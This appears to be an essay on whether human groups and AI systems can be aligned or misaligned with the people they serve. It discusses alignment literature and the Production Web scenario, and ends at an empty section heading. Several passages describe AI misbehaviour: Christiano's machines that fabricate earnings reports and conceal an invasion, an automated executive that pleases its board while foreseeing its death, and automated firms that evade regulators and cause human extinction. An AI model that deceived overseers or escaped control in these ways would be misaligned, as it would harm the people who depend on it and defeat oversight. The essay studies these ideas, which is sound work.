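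Bigger groups generally agree on less. Korinek and Balwit suggest that, even across the whole world, almost everyone would want AI to be safe enough to avoid human extinction, and nearly everyone would reject a superhuman AI that replaced all human labour and left people without the means to live. By the standard of such shared preferences, a group is misaligned with humanity if it tries to bring about something that nearly everyone thinks is worse than an available alternative. Most political decisions don't involve such wide agreement, so we can't use this standard to judge them.

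### Is there a humanity to align with?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller doubts that even this much is possible. He complains that alignment researchers tend to imagine an AI serving either a single user or all of humanity, and to ignore the groups in between. A household robot, for example, might have to serve two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. They will want different things, and the family as a whole may have no collective preference.

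Miller thinks the problem gets worse as the group gets larger. Biologists explain the behaviour of animals, including humans, in terms of interests that partly overlap and partly conflict, whether between genes, individuals or groups. Miller concludes that there are no "humans in general" with whom an AI could be aligned. He argues from game theory that no single agent can represent the collective interests of a group whose members' interests conflict, except in special cases such as choosing which side of the road to drive on. He doesn't think everyone shares even the aim of avoiding extinction, since some people think humanity should die out and others look forward to the end of the world for religious reasons. He fears that an AI supposedly serving everyone would serve whoever controlled its training.

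This last worry is a good one, and it applies to governments as well as to AI. But the general argument requires too much agreement. Two heirs fighting over a house both want it not to burn down, so an agent can serve them both by calling the fire brigade, without having any view about who should inherit. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) rejects the idea that alignment would require all humans to agree on every issue. A preference against extinction can also be nearly universal even if a few people dissent. Some of Miller's examples conflict with that preference less than they seem to. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children, which is quite different from wanting an AI to kill them.

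The overlap may be less reliable in unfamiliar situations. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the blogger Scott Alexander's observation that moral systems mostly agree about ordinary cases, such as stealing from the poor, but diverge when taken to extremes. For example, people who want to maximise happiness and people who want only to minimise suffering can support the same charities. But if each could rearrange the universe, the first would fill it with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to give an AI unlimited power and a description of human values. It matters less when judging a dye works, or even most states, because they usually face the kinds of choices that people have some experience judging.

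### Can humanity fail by its own standards?

Suppose that human values are whatever humanity collectively pursues. Then humanity can't be misaligned with them, because anything it pursues counts as one of its values. If it fights wars and overfishes the oceans, we would have to conclude that it values war and overfishing.

This definition is close to a common method. Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices, which they call revealed preference. Smart and colleagues found that 82 per cent of the papers they read used preferences as a stand-in for values, and they criticise the field for assuming that people's values can be learned from their behaviour. If we apply this method to humanity as a whole, the reasoning becomes circular, because we infer humanity's values from its behaviour and then judge the same behaviour against those values.

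Inferring values from choices goes wrong for groups even if we trust it for individuals. Suppose two boats fish the same lake. If both stop for the winter, each will earn 3 next year. If both keep fishing, each will earn 1. If only one keeps fishing, it will earn 4 and the other will earn nothing. Each captain does better by fishing, whatever the other does, so both keep fishing and earn 1. Both would gladly sign an agreement to stop, but someone who inferred their values from the result would think they preferred 1 each to 3 each. Each captain's choice shows what that captain prefers to do given what the other might do, and neither had the chance to choose for both.

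If values are what people endorse, humanity's behaviour can differ from its values, and we can find out whether it does. For instance, we could ask the captains what they endorse and compare that with what they do, just as pollsters can compare a government's policy with what the public says it wants. A difference might be a failure of alignment or of something else, but it is no longer true by definition that humanity is aligned with its own values. The people we are judging still supply the standard, but this is no more circular than saying that a smoker who wants to quit and lights another cigarette is failing by their own standards.

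The values people now endorse may not be a good enough standard either. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that we can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or already believe, because they could be mistaken. A society can sincerely endorse something terrible. We then need to appeal to what its members would think if they weren't mistaken in order to say that it is failing by its own standards.

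### What people would want

The best-known account of such idealised values is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is really in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Fred is making the same kind of mistake as the assistant who bought apples for someone who likes oranges, except that Fred is mistaken about how to get what he himself wants.

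Coherent extrapolated volition takes this idea much further and applies it to everyone. We are to imagine what people would want after several changes:

- They know more, as Fred would if he looked in the boxes.
- They think faster and better, and so notice easier ways to get what they want.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says that this is to protect others, but really he just hates him. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less, then killing Steve is not part of his volition.
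- They have "grown up farther together", which means that they have gone on talking to and influencing each other, as people do, and haven't reached their conclusions alone.

The result covers only what these improved people would agree on. Agreement depends on how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong and clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also thinks it should take less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. For example, if our improved selves had changed almost beyond recognition and valued cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand, that may be a good reason not to destroy the cheesecake we have, but it is a poor reason to fill our lives with it.

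Yudkowsky proposed this as a starting goal for a superintelligent AI, which could then find out whether humanity wanted it to have some other goal. He didn't offer it as a test for human groups, and he said he might abandon the idea within a year. But the idea explains how a whole society could fail by its own standards. One of his reasons for proposing it was that people once regarded slavery as normal, and we may be doing something now that will horrify us when we understand it.

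Slavery is not quite the best example, because we can condemn it without idealised values. It affected enslaved people, who had not agreed to it. Idealised values make more difference where the victims can't object, or where nobody has yet thought of objecting. Yudkowsky's list of practices that people might one day find horrifying includes keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

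By this standard, a group fails if it pursues something that people would reject if they knew more and had thought longer. A group that honestly tries to find out what people would want can be intent-aligned with them even when it gets the answer wrong. How a group treats criticism is evidence of whether it is trying. A state that makes it a crime to report on prison conditions, like the assistant who buys apples for ten years and never asks, seems not to be trying to find out what people want.

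Letting a government decide what its citizens would want if they were wiser is dangerous. Yudkowsky says that people should not normally extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If a politician claims to be doing what a citizen would want while that citizen protests, we shouldn't believe the politician. We may be able to use idealised values to criticise a government without allowing it to overrule anyone.

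The usual objection is that people might never agree, however wise they became. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, call the assumption that people would eventually agree the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". They point to disagreements that seem to survive education, information and time to think, and propose treating disagreement as permanent. Carlsmith says that strong convergence is a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. Some recent work on AI doesn't depend on it. *Positive Alignment* (2026), for example, aims to help people flourish without assuming that their flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. There is also no reason to think that Arrow's theorem would stop applying to wiser people. Our three households might think about the dye works for much longer and still end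 up with the same cycle.

This objection is much stronger against using idealised values as a complete plan for the future than against using them as a test. Yudkowsky himself wanted the AI to leave options open where people's wishes diverge, and to shut down safely if those wishes were too chaotic to predict. We can call a group misaligned if it is pursuing something that nearly everyone would reject on reflection. If people would still disagree about the group's goal after reflection, we can't say whether the group is misaligned.

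*Position* (2026), a paper on what AI should aim for, raises a different problem. An AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition would deceive people for their own good if idealised humanity approved of doing so. The paper would require honesty whatever idealised humanity thought. Someone who agrees is measuring groups against a moral principle rather than against what anyone wants.

### Shared judgements of what is acceptable

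Gillian Hadfield, the economist and legal scholar who gave the talk *Alignment is social*, thinks that what matters is which behaviour a society has settled on as acceptable, and that it is a mistake to start from what people want. The institutions that settle this include courts and parliaments, but also conversations about whether it was all right for a colleague to leave the milk out.

Hadfield's example of a very old rule comes from hunter-gatherers, among whom anyone in the camp when there is food gets to eat, even if they did nothing to collect it. Some of those who collected it might prefer to keep it, but they share it because everyone knows the rule and because others, including people who haven't lost anything themselves, will criticise or punish those who break it. Hadfield's point is that the members can predict these judgements. Even a "silly" rule, whose content doesn't directly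 affect anyone's welfare, can help keep the system going.

Leibo and colleagues take a similar view. People who dislike a ruling and don't share the judge's values may still obey it because they accept the court's procedure, fear the police, or are in the habit of obeying.

On this view, the dye works fails the town if it does something the town treats as unacceptable. What the town treats as unacceptable is often easier to establish than what it wants. The households couldn't rank their three options, but they could probably settle whether a company may make that much noise at two in the morning. Three voters can always settle one yes-or-no question by majority, although their answers to several questions may conflict, as the three judges' did.

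The approach works less well when we want to judge the whole society. A slaveholding society that punished anyone who helped a runaway had brought behaviour into line with its dominant judgements. If those judgements are the standard, such a society was aligned, and the circularity returns. Hadfield mainly tries to explain and predict how such systems behave, rather than say what they should do. When an audience member worried about institutions drifting away from what people want, Hadfield allowed that one could certainly call it a mistake for the United States to have given corporations rights that let them finance political campaigns. But calling it a mistake requires a standard other than the institutions that made the decision, and the natural one seems to be what people endorse, now or on reflection.

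### Humans who serve ants

The standard doesn't have to come from humans. Vincent Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* imagines people who are aligned with ants. They do what ants would want "by the ants' own concepts", rather than look after ants in the way we would think best. The chapter contains seven short memoirs by such people, each aligned in a different way.

In the first case, humans build bridges for the ants and risk their lives to spear anteaters. They have never studied disease, because no ant could want them to, so when the ants start dying of one, they carry on building bridges. In the second case, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, drop them beside the ants and spear them, usually before they harm the ants. Conitzer thinks that if the ants could understand this, they would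 rather have had no humans.

Later memoirs describe attempts to do better. Some humans discover that a fungus is killing the ants, but they are allowed to act only in ways an ant could recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do. It decides that some of them would like to travel at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood space travel would no longer be much like an ant.

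Conitzer's subject is superintelligent AI, which might be as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, and he doesn't find a fully satisfactory way to align it. But because the agents in his stories are humans, the stories also show that we can judge a human group by what an outsider wants. The anteater farmers are organised, good at their work and happy with the results, but they are misaligned with the ants. This judgement isn't circular, because the ants had no part in deciding what the farmers would do.

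The ants lack the concepts to ask for most of what would help them. The dye works' neighbours have less of this problem, because they can learn what a filter is and complain that there isn't one. Babies and animals are more like the ants, so the people who speak for them have to do some guessing, as the Council does. The guess is sometimes easy. For example, a fishing fleet is not aligned with cod. Whether it should be is a moral question that the definition of alignment doesn't answer.

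## How can a failure of ability be told from a failure of alignment?

A group that serves people badly may have been trying to help them but lacked the knowledge, skill or means, or it may have been trying to do something else. We need to know which, because the remedies differ. If a charity buys useless textbooks while sincerely trying to help, better information would help it choose better. A cynical charity already knows the textbooks are useless, and management training would only help it raise more money.

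### Motivation and competence

When Christiano published his definition of alignment, Rohin Shah commented that there are two ways to divide the work of building an AI that does what people want. The first, which Shah called definition and optimisation, is to define the behaviour people want and then find a way to produce it. The second, which he called motivation and competence, is to build an AI that is trying to do what people want and then make it competent enough to succeed.

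A government that wants good hospitals faces a similar choice. It could write down exactly what a good hospital achieves and pay each hospital according to its score, or it could look for doctors who want their patients to get well and train them.

Shah preferred to think in terms of motivation and competence, mainly because this puts the most urgent difficulty under motivation. An AI that is trying to help will still make mistakes, but Shah thought they were much less likely to cause something like human extinction. Mistakes in defining the goal are more dangerous because, according to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes a worse guide to what people care about once someone tries hard to improve it. If the government pays for short waiting lists, for example, a hospital can shorten its list by turning away patients who need long treatment. A doctor who cares about patients but has odd ideas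 about diet will probably do less damage.

People also show that the motivation half is achievable. Shah could easily imagine a person sincerely trying to help, but not one who could work out the best possible behaviour for somebody else's goals. However, Shah admitted that talk of motives is informal, whereas researchers who define a goal and optimise for it can use the mathematics of expected utility.

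Wei Dai objected that this division moves some urgent problems into the "competence" half, where they look less important. A well-meaning AI might give people new powers faster than their moral ideas could adapt, or sincerely offer them an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Christiano agreed that these problems are real and that nobody should use a definition to decide which problems come first. The same caution applies to human groups, because a government that causes a famine by misjudging the harvest may kill as many people as one that does so on purpose.

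### What the agent could easily have found out

Christiano used a practical test of motive when discussing a story he wrote about AI going wrong. He called the machines misaligned because they do things they could easily tell their operators don't want. One automated factory fabricates its earnings reports, although it understands that people will be unhappy when they find out months later. A defence system lets invaders take over a city as long as they help maintain the illusion that it is safe. The machines can predict that people would object, so ignorance can't explain their behaviour.

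The test covers what an agent could easily find out as well as what it knows, so an agent can't excuse itself by avoiding the evidence. The cynical charity has read the evaluation of its textbooks, so it fails the test. A charity that leaves the evaluation unopened for a year may not know the results, but it could find out in an afternoon. If it were trying to teach children to read, it would probably take the time. By contrast, a builder who used asbestos before anyone had connected it with disease couldn't easily have discovered the harm.

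"Easily" has no exact threshold, and tired or busy people overlook obvious things. Hindsight also makes the answer look easier to find than it was. After a bank collapses, investigators may discover a memo that predicted it. The memo is less damning if there were five hundred others predicting disasters that never happened.

### Supplying what was missing

If alignment is a matter of motive, as *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* maintains, we can also test for it by giving the agent the knowledge or means it seemed to lack, changing nothing else, and seeing what it does. The buyer of apples switches to oranges when told that H prefers them, whereas the cynical charity orders more books even when told again that its books don't work.

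A test for telling the two apart should supply knowledge or means, not a reward. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the log of a 2021 online discussion, contains extreme examples. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, remarks there that he could help aliens to optimise their world but wouldn't be motivated to. Yudkowsky says much the same about the Babyeaters, imaginary aliens who eat their babies. He understands what it would mean to help them on their own terms, and he would do it if some vastly powerful being paid him enough. The payment would change his behaviour, but it wouldn't show that he had wanted to help all along and lacked only the means.

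Agents with almost any aim will respond to a large enough reward or punishment. If the dye factory stops polluting the river when the government starts fining it, we still don't know whether it was ever trying to keep the river clean. If it stops when someone shows the managers that the dye is toxic, that is much better evidence of good intentions, unless they also realise they could now go to prison.

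A negative result is harder to interpret, because the agent may still lack something else it needs. For example, a charity that learns its books are useless may keep buying them because it can't find any tutors.

### Two firms and an agreement

Members of a group can each have all the knowledge and skill they need and still lack a way to make promises the others can rely on. Suppose two firms install lifts. Each can be careful and test every cable, or be fast and test only a few. The table shows how each outcome scores for a firm, counting everything the firm cares about.

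| | The other firm is careful | The other firm is fast |
|---|---|---|
| This firm is careful | 3 | 0 |
| This firm is fast | 4 | 1 |

These are the same numbers as for the two boats on the lake, so each firm does better by being fast whatever the other does. Both end up with 1, when they could have had 3.

Now suppose the firms can sign a binding agreement that each will be careful if the other is. Neither can still hope to be the only fast firm, and each gets 3 with the agreement and 1 without it, so both sign. They had preferred careful work all along but lacked the ability to coordinate.

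But suppose customers can't tell a tested cable from an untested one, so careful work brings in little extra business. If both firms are careful, each now gets ½, and the other numbers stay the same. Being fast is still better whatever the other firm does, so both are fast and get 1 each, as before. This time they will refuse the agreement, because they prefer 1 to ½. Their passengers don't get the result they prefer because of what the firms are trying to do.

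An observer who saw only two fast firms couldn't tell which of these games they were playing. Offering the firms an agreement reveals which, provided that the agreement adds a new option without adding a reward or penalty. A regulator who fined every fast firm 4 would make both firms careful in either game, and so would learn nothing about their aims. Real agreements often add both a new option and a reward or penalty. The Montreal Protocol let countries protect the ozone layer together, but it also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, so a country may have joined mainly to protect its exports.

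Signing shows only that the firms weren't determined to do careless work. It doesn't show that they care about their passengers, since they may be like the greengrocer who delivers oranges only for the money. To find out whether they are intent-aligned with the passengers, we would have to see what they do when safety requires them to give something up.

Refusing an agreement isn't conclusive evidence of bad aims either. A firm might want both firms to be careful but doubt that anyone could check the other's cables, or it might be holding out for better terms. We can blame its aims with more confidence if it turns down an agreement that it knows everyone would keep.

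### Consistent and scattered errors

Often nobody can run an experiment like this, but the pattern of past mistakes can still be evidence. Suppose two tax offices each owe refunds of 10 to four identical households. One office pays them 7, 7, 7 and 7. The other pays 7, 13, 7 and 13. Every payment is wrong by 3, so the average squared error is 9 for both offices. But we would naturally suspect that the office that always pays too little is trying to keep the money, and that the other is disorganized.

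Statisticians separate these patterns with the formula

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the difference between the average result and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of the results from their own average. The office that always pays 7 has a bias of −3 and no variance. The erratic office pays 10 on average, so it has no bias, but its variance is 9.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions don't serve any goal. They measured the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which they call error-incoherence. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if all its errors are inconsistent.

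The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025 and are now well behind the best models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming problems, and questions about safety, such as how the model would feel about being disconnected. The models attempted each task at least 30 times. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

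The clearest finding was that errors became more scattered the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Long attempts were much less consistent than short attempts at the same question, though about as accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make more scattered ones on the hardest questions, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues take their results as some evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that tries to run a nuclear power plant but causes a meltdown because it gets distracted by French poetry.

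The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (the research came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic) points out that bias can come from a lack of ability. One of the paper's experiments trained tiny models to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. The smaller models missed more consistently than the larger ones, but nobody would attribute this to a different goal. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question also counts as perfectly consistent. And if an agent rarely makes mistakes, those few could be entirely random even while it pursues a terrible goal very effectively.

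One of the paper's authors partly agreed in the comments. The author said they had measured only whether a model makes the same errors from one attempt to the next, which is narrower than "coherence" suggests, and that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment.

The critique is right that consistent errors don't establish a wrong aim, and this matters even more for groups. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from a model reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias, as theory predicts. Averaging has a similar effect in human committees. Suppose that one judge's errors have a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9, so that variance makes up nine tenths of the total error. If nine such judges err independently and average their verdicts, the variance falls to 1, which is half of the total. With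 81 judges, it is a tenth. The group's remaining errors now look much more deliberate, although no judge's aims have changed.

Consistent errors can also come from the instructions. Yudkowsky describes an AI that learns from people's ratings of what is good. If the raters have a common bias, such as treating losses differently from equal gains, an AI that perfectly learns what they reward will learn the bias too. He stresses that the AI has not made a mistake. Similarly, a hospital that turns away patients who need long treatment may be doing exactly what the government pays it to do.

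Errors that look random can still come from a failure of alignment. A corrupt safety inspector may pass one dangerous lift and fail the next, with no apparent pattern until someone compares the results with the bribes in the inspector's bank statements. So it is more useful to ask what predicts the errors than how much they vary. A tax office's mistakes are suspicious if they always save it money, but they are probably a failure of ability if they always cost it money.

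Nobody seems to have measured the bias and variance of real organisations in this way, but Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later worked on the study of language models, asked people for their impressions. The fourteen volunteers all had or were working towards doctorates. Some of them listed 60 AI models, animals and other organisms, famous people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well one fixed set of goals could explain each entry's behaviour. They didn't know what hypothesis the survey was testing. On average, organisations that the first group ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent by the second, and the same was true of living creatures and AI models.

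If this is right, large, clever organisations should fail more often through muddle than through malice. But the survey is weak evidence. Sohl-Dickstein calls it a pilot and notes that the volunteers disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have seen no plan where there was a complicated one they didn't understand.

Even a muddled organisation can be very effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that what an agent can achieve is roughly its total ability times the fraction it applies coherently. By that rule, a small firm with 10 units of ability that applies half of them coherently can achieve 5 units' worth, while a large firm with 1,000 units that applies only a tenth of them coherently can still achieve 100.

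### Can we separate alignment from ability at all?

All these tests assume that an agent's aims are separate from its abilities. Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI safety, denies this in *ALBA*, a post about Christiano's plan to use weak aligned agents to train stronger ones. He imagines agents that pursue a measure, r, which matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones that people have thought of. The weak agents do only good. Each new agent pursues r with more power than the last, until one is powerful enough to push the world into circumstances that nobody had considered. There, r no longer matches happiness, and the agent maximises r with disastrous results.

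Armstrong asks when the agents became misaligned. In one sense it was at the end, when they became able to do harm, and in another it was at the beginning, when they received the goal r, which stayed the same as their power grew. Armstrong concludes that it makes little sense to call an agent aligned without saying how capable it is.

The same thing could happen to a fishing village where everybody tries to catch as many fish as possible. With rowing boats, this feeds the village without harming the fish stock, but with trawlers it wipes out the stock. The villagers may feel they have been doing the same thing all along.

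Christiano replied that it was reasonable to doubt whether his concepts made sense, but that the objection fails if "aligned" means trying one's best to do what people want. Suppose an agent tells its more powerful successor to maximise r, when people can clearly see that this would be worse for them than staying in control. That agent doesn't seem to be trying to do what they want, though Christiano allowed that it might instead be incompetent, for example because it doesn't know how to tell the successor to leave people in control. On this view, we should ask what the villagers wanted. If they wanted fish in order to feed the village, they will cut back when they see the stock falling, provided they can agree on how. If they just wanted fish, they won't cut back, and their aim did no damage earlier only because they were using rowing boats.

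I think this answers Armstrong's claim that the distinction makes no sense, but it leaves a serious practical difficulty.

We can watch the villagers in their rowing boats for years without learning which of these they want. Good behaviour by a weak agent is poor evidence of how it would behave with more power.

The distinction also breaks down for very weak agents. Christiano concedes this for the assistant too limited to recognise H, and Shah thought it meaningless to ask whether a program that reads handwritten digits is trying to help anyone. A group can be too weak in the same way even when its members are clever, because it needs working procedures before it can have an aim. A committee that contradicts itself at every meeting lacks the ability to form an aim, so we cannot meaningfully ask about its motives.

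Most firms and states fall between these extremes. They are capable enough to find out what people want from them, and people can usually tell whether they are getting it. The distinction between ability and alignment is therefore usable for them, though a single failure can have both causes. A careless firm that also wants to cut corners would have to hire better engineers and also change its aims.

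### When the people who know can't act

An individual who knows something can usually act on it, but in a group, one member may know something that the members with the authority to act on it do not. Yudkowsky mentions this difference when Shah asks why people who do science don't sacrifice everything else to it. He answers that a sensible person who pursues one thing for the sake of another has a natural reason not to wreck the second in the process. Someone who buys a ladder to clean the gutters won't tear down the gutters to make room for the ladder. Groups find this harder, he says, because of their "cognitive and motivational partitioning". The department that buys the ladders may not know about the gutters, or may not care about them.

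The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is a real example. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in cold weather because the rubber seals might fail. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. The senior officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' objections. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch, and all seven people on board died.

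The presidential commission that investigated the disaster applied something like the counterfactual test and concluded that the senior officials would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. That makes their decision look like a failure of ability, since the organisation couldn't get what its contractor's engineers knew to them. The contractor's managers are harder to judge, and the verdict on them may differ, because they had heard the warning and approved the launch anyway. They may have been putting a customer's wishes before the crew's safety, or they may have honestly thought that the evidence was too thin.

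We should also ask why the knowledge didn't reach the people making the decisions. In the earlier example, a charity's field officer has read the evaluation but never told the trustees. If we send the trustees a copy and they stop buying textbooks, that doesn't show that they only lacked information. The officer may have kept quiet because the trustees had dismissed the last person who brought them bad news. In that case, the charity is partly responsible for its own ignorance, and sending one evaluation won't fix the problem. A better test would be to offer the trustees a cheap and reliable way for field staff to report problems. Trustees who want the children to learn to read have good reason to accept it, and to keep using it after the first unwelcome report.

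## Can well-aligned members make up a misaligned whole?

A charity's trustees, staff and donors can all want children to learn to read while the charity goes on buying useless books. But the trustees have authority over the whole charity, so they can fix this once they know. An economy has no equivalent of trustees. Even if every company faithfully served its owners, the companies might together do something none of the owners wanted, and nobody would be responsible for stopping them.

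In March 2021, Andrew Critch described how this could lead to human extinction in his post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Commenters argued at length about whether the companies he imagined were serving their owners at all.

### The Production Web

The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Technology companies use it to build software that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it, and some firms even automate the job of chief executive.

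The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they do more and more of their business with each other. Together with new factories whose robots can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that can run without input from companies outside it. One company develops a version of the management software that can do engineering, including improving the software itself. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers with machines, and the workers have left with generous payoffs.

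For a while people do very well, because goods are plentiful and cheap. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, because the companies no longer use human currencies or leave a paper trail. Nobody can prove harm in court while prices are so low. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended to shut down, and people depend on them for their basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

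Critch then retells the story with different actors, and humanity dies out in every version. In one, the software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, and the stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. A much faster version starts with automated traders in a new digital currency. By the end of the first year they are giving away 100,000 houses a day, so it is hard to campaign against them.

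### A process that doesn't depend on who carries it out

According to Critch, the versions all end the same way because competitive pressure to produce drives each of them. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning a group process that continues no matter which members carry out its steps.

His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. The people at the front make most of the choices and the people at the back mostly follow, but they may change places several times on the way. It doesn't much matter who leads, so the process is also agent-agnostic.

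Critch suspects that, in a dangerous economic process, changing the conditions under which all the companies compete may be easier than shutting down one company or fixing its software. Intervening in one company may also achieve little if a competitor takes over its part. Similarly, someone who wants to keep one friend from going to a restaurant with a group may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

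A robust process usually has a control loop, something that pushes it back on course after a disturbance. For example, a straggler who can see the group hurries to catch up. In the Production Web, a firm that automates slowly loses business to firms that automate quickly, so the economy keeps automating whatever any one firm decides.

Critch finds the same pattern in war. Two countries each threaten to annihilate the other if it attacks, and then one country's detection system malfunctions. Machines launch the retaliation automatically in one version of the story, and officers launch it under public orders in another. It doesn't matter which of them does it, because the practice of deterring threats with threats turns the false alarm into a war. Such processes can also be useful. Critch would welcome a competitive market in ways of regulating AI, because it could keep producing safeguards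 even as individual regulators came and went.

He declines to call these processes agents because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth. He does sketch how a process could count as an agent if it runs on other agents, has a boundary that cuts across theirs, and tends to keep working when somebody interferes with one of them. But "agent" suggests something with beliefs and aims, and competitive pressure has no judgements that it could correct, so it fails Pettit's test for a group agent. People who treated it as an agent might waste time asking what it wants instead of finding out what keeps it going.

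Critch thinks that explaining the Production Web by what each company did is compatible with explaining it by competitive pressure, just as chemistry and biology are compatible accounts of the body. The first explanation suggests giving every agent a strong preference against human extinction, while the second suggests reducing the pressure. He thinks we arguably need both remedies.

### Which decision would an aligned chief executive take?

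Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, replied in the comments that the machines in the story seemed misaligned in the ordinary sense, because the management programs weren't aligned with their own users and owners. Kosoy agreed that having many AIs could create further problems. AIs faithful to different people might harm each other's principals, as fishing crews do, or an aligned AI might have to compete with unaligned ones already in use. But the story didn't seem to Kosoy to be about either problem.

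Critch asked Kosoy whether she was inferring misalignment from the bad ending or could point to a particular decision that a faithful system wouldn't have made. The question was reasonable, since you can't tell from a bad outcome alone what anyone was trying to do.

In reply, Paul Christiano asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would try to maximise production. He argued that such a company would automate, trade and produce as efficiently as any other, but would then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished, and they would presumably want enough oxygen to breathe. If oxygen were running out, an aligned AI would work as hard to secure it as the machines in the story work to secure electricity. And if the company were drifting towards disaster, an aligned chief executive would tell the board.

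Christiano asked Critch what decisions an aligned chief executive makes as its company stops benefiting people. He could think of two possible answers. The aligned executives might have handed over to unaligned ones, in which case Kosoy was right. Or they might still want to help people, but any company that did so would lose to its competitors. If so, Christiano wanted to know what they had to sacrifice, and why they couldn't accumulate resources in much the same way as everyone else and remain willing to spend them as the shareholders asked.

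Christiano added that the argument seemed to apply equally well to humans trading today. People who produce more also gain more influence, yet most of what people make ends up as something people want. Critch accepted the comparison but found it less reassuring. He thought humanity was on a slippery slope, though he didn't think it had mostly lost sight of its basic goals. He also thought many people already feel used by their employers in ways that have nothing to do with their values. Christiano thought people were, if anything, making too little.

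Critch answered the question about the chief executive with a story. At first the automated executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects it. Then the board notices that the meetings are slowing the company down and tells the executive to act without them. The executive may warn that its decisions will suit the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never agree to stop together, and antitrust law may make it harder for them to try. The failure is therefore in the bargaining between the boards, since the executive has followed its instructions. The boards are like the two lift firms that would both sign an agreement to test every cable.

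Christiano didn't accept that this executive was aligned. He considered it typical misalignment to keep a board happy from day to day while drifting away from what it really wants, or to do good things only when somebody can check while understanding that your actions will lead to your principal's death.

If intent alignment means trying to do what the principal wants, Christiano's argument is stronger than Critch's. A board that tells its executive to hurry has accepted some extra mistakes, but not its own death. An executive that foresees the board's death and keeps quiet isn't trying to do what the board wants. Critch's executive can remain aligned only if it doesn't foresee the disaster, or if it gives a clear warning and the board overrules it.

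Another commenter developed the first possibility, using the war example. Two governments hand their military decisions to AIs that are trying to help but are bad at this kind of bargaining. The AIs commit to instant retaliation and sincerely advise their governments that this is the best strategy. A false alarm then starts a war that neither side can stop. The obvious objection is that an AI good enough to put in charge of nuclear weapons should foresee this risk. The commenter replied that leaders might see the AI outperform people at many other tasks and wrongly assume that it would do so at this one. The story is coherent, but it depends on incompetence as much as on failed bargaining.

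On the second possibility, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that if AIs are aligned enough not to lie to their own governments about a coming extermination, the leaders of a few powerful countries will hear about it. These leaders, he said, already regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons, have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons, and are few enough to make a bargain feasible. Critch was less optimistic. He estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would loosen their control over their technology this century until it killed everyone. He put the chance of a takeover by a single AI power at about 3 per cent at most.

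### How much does it cost to look after people?

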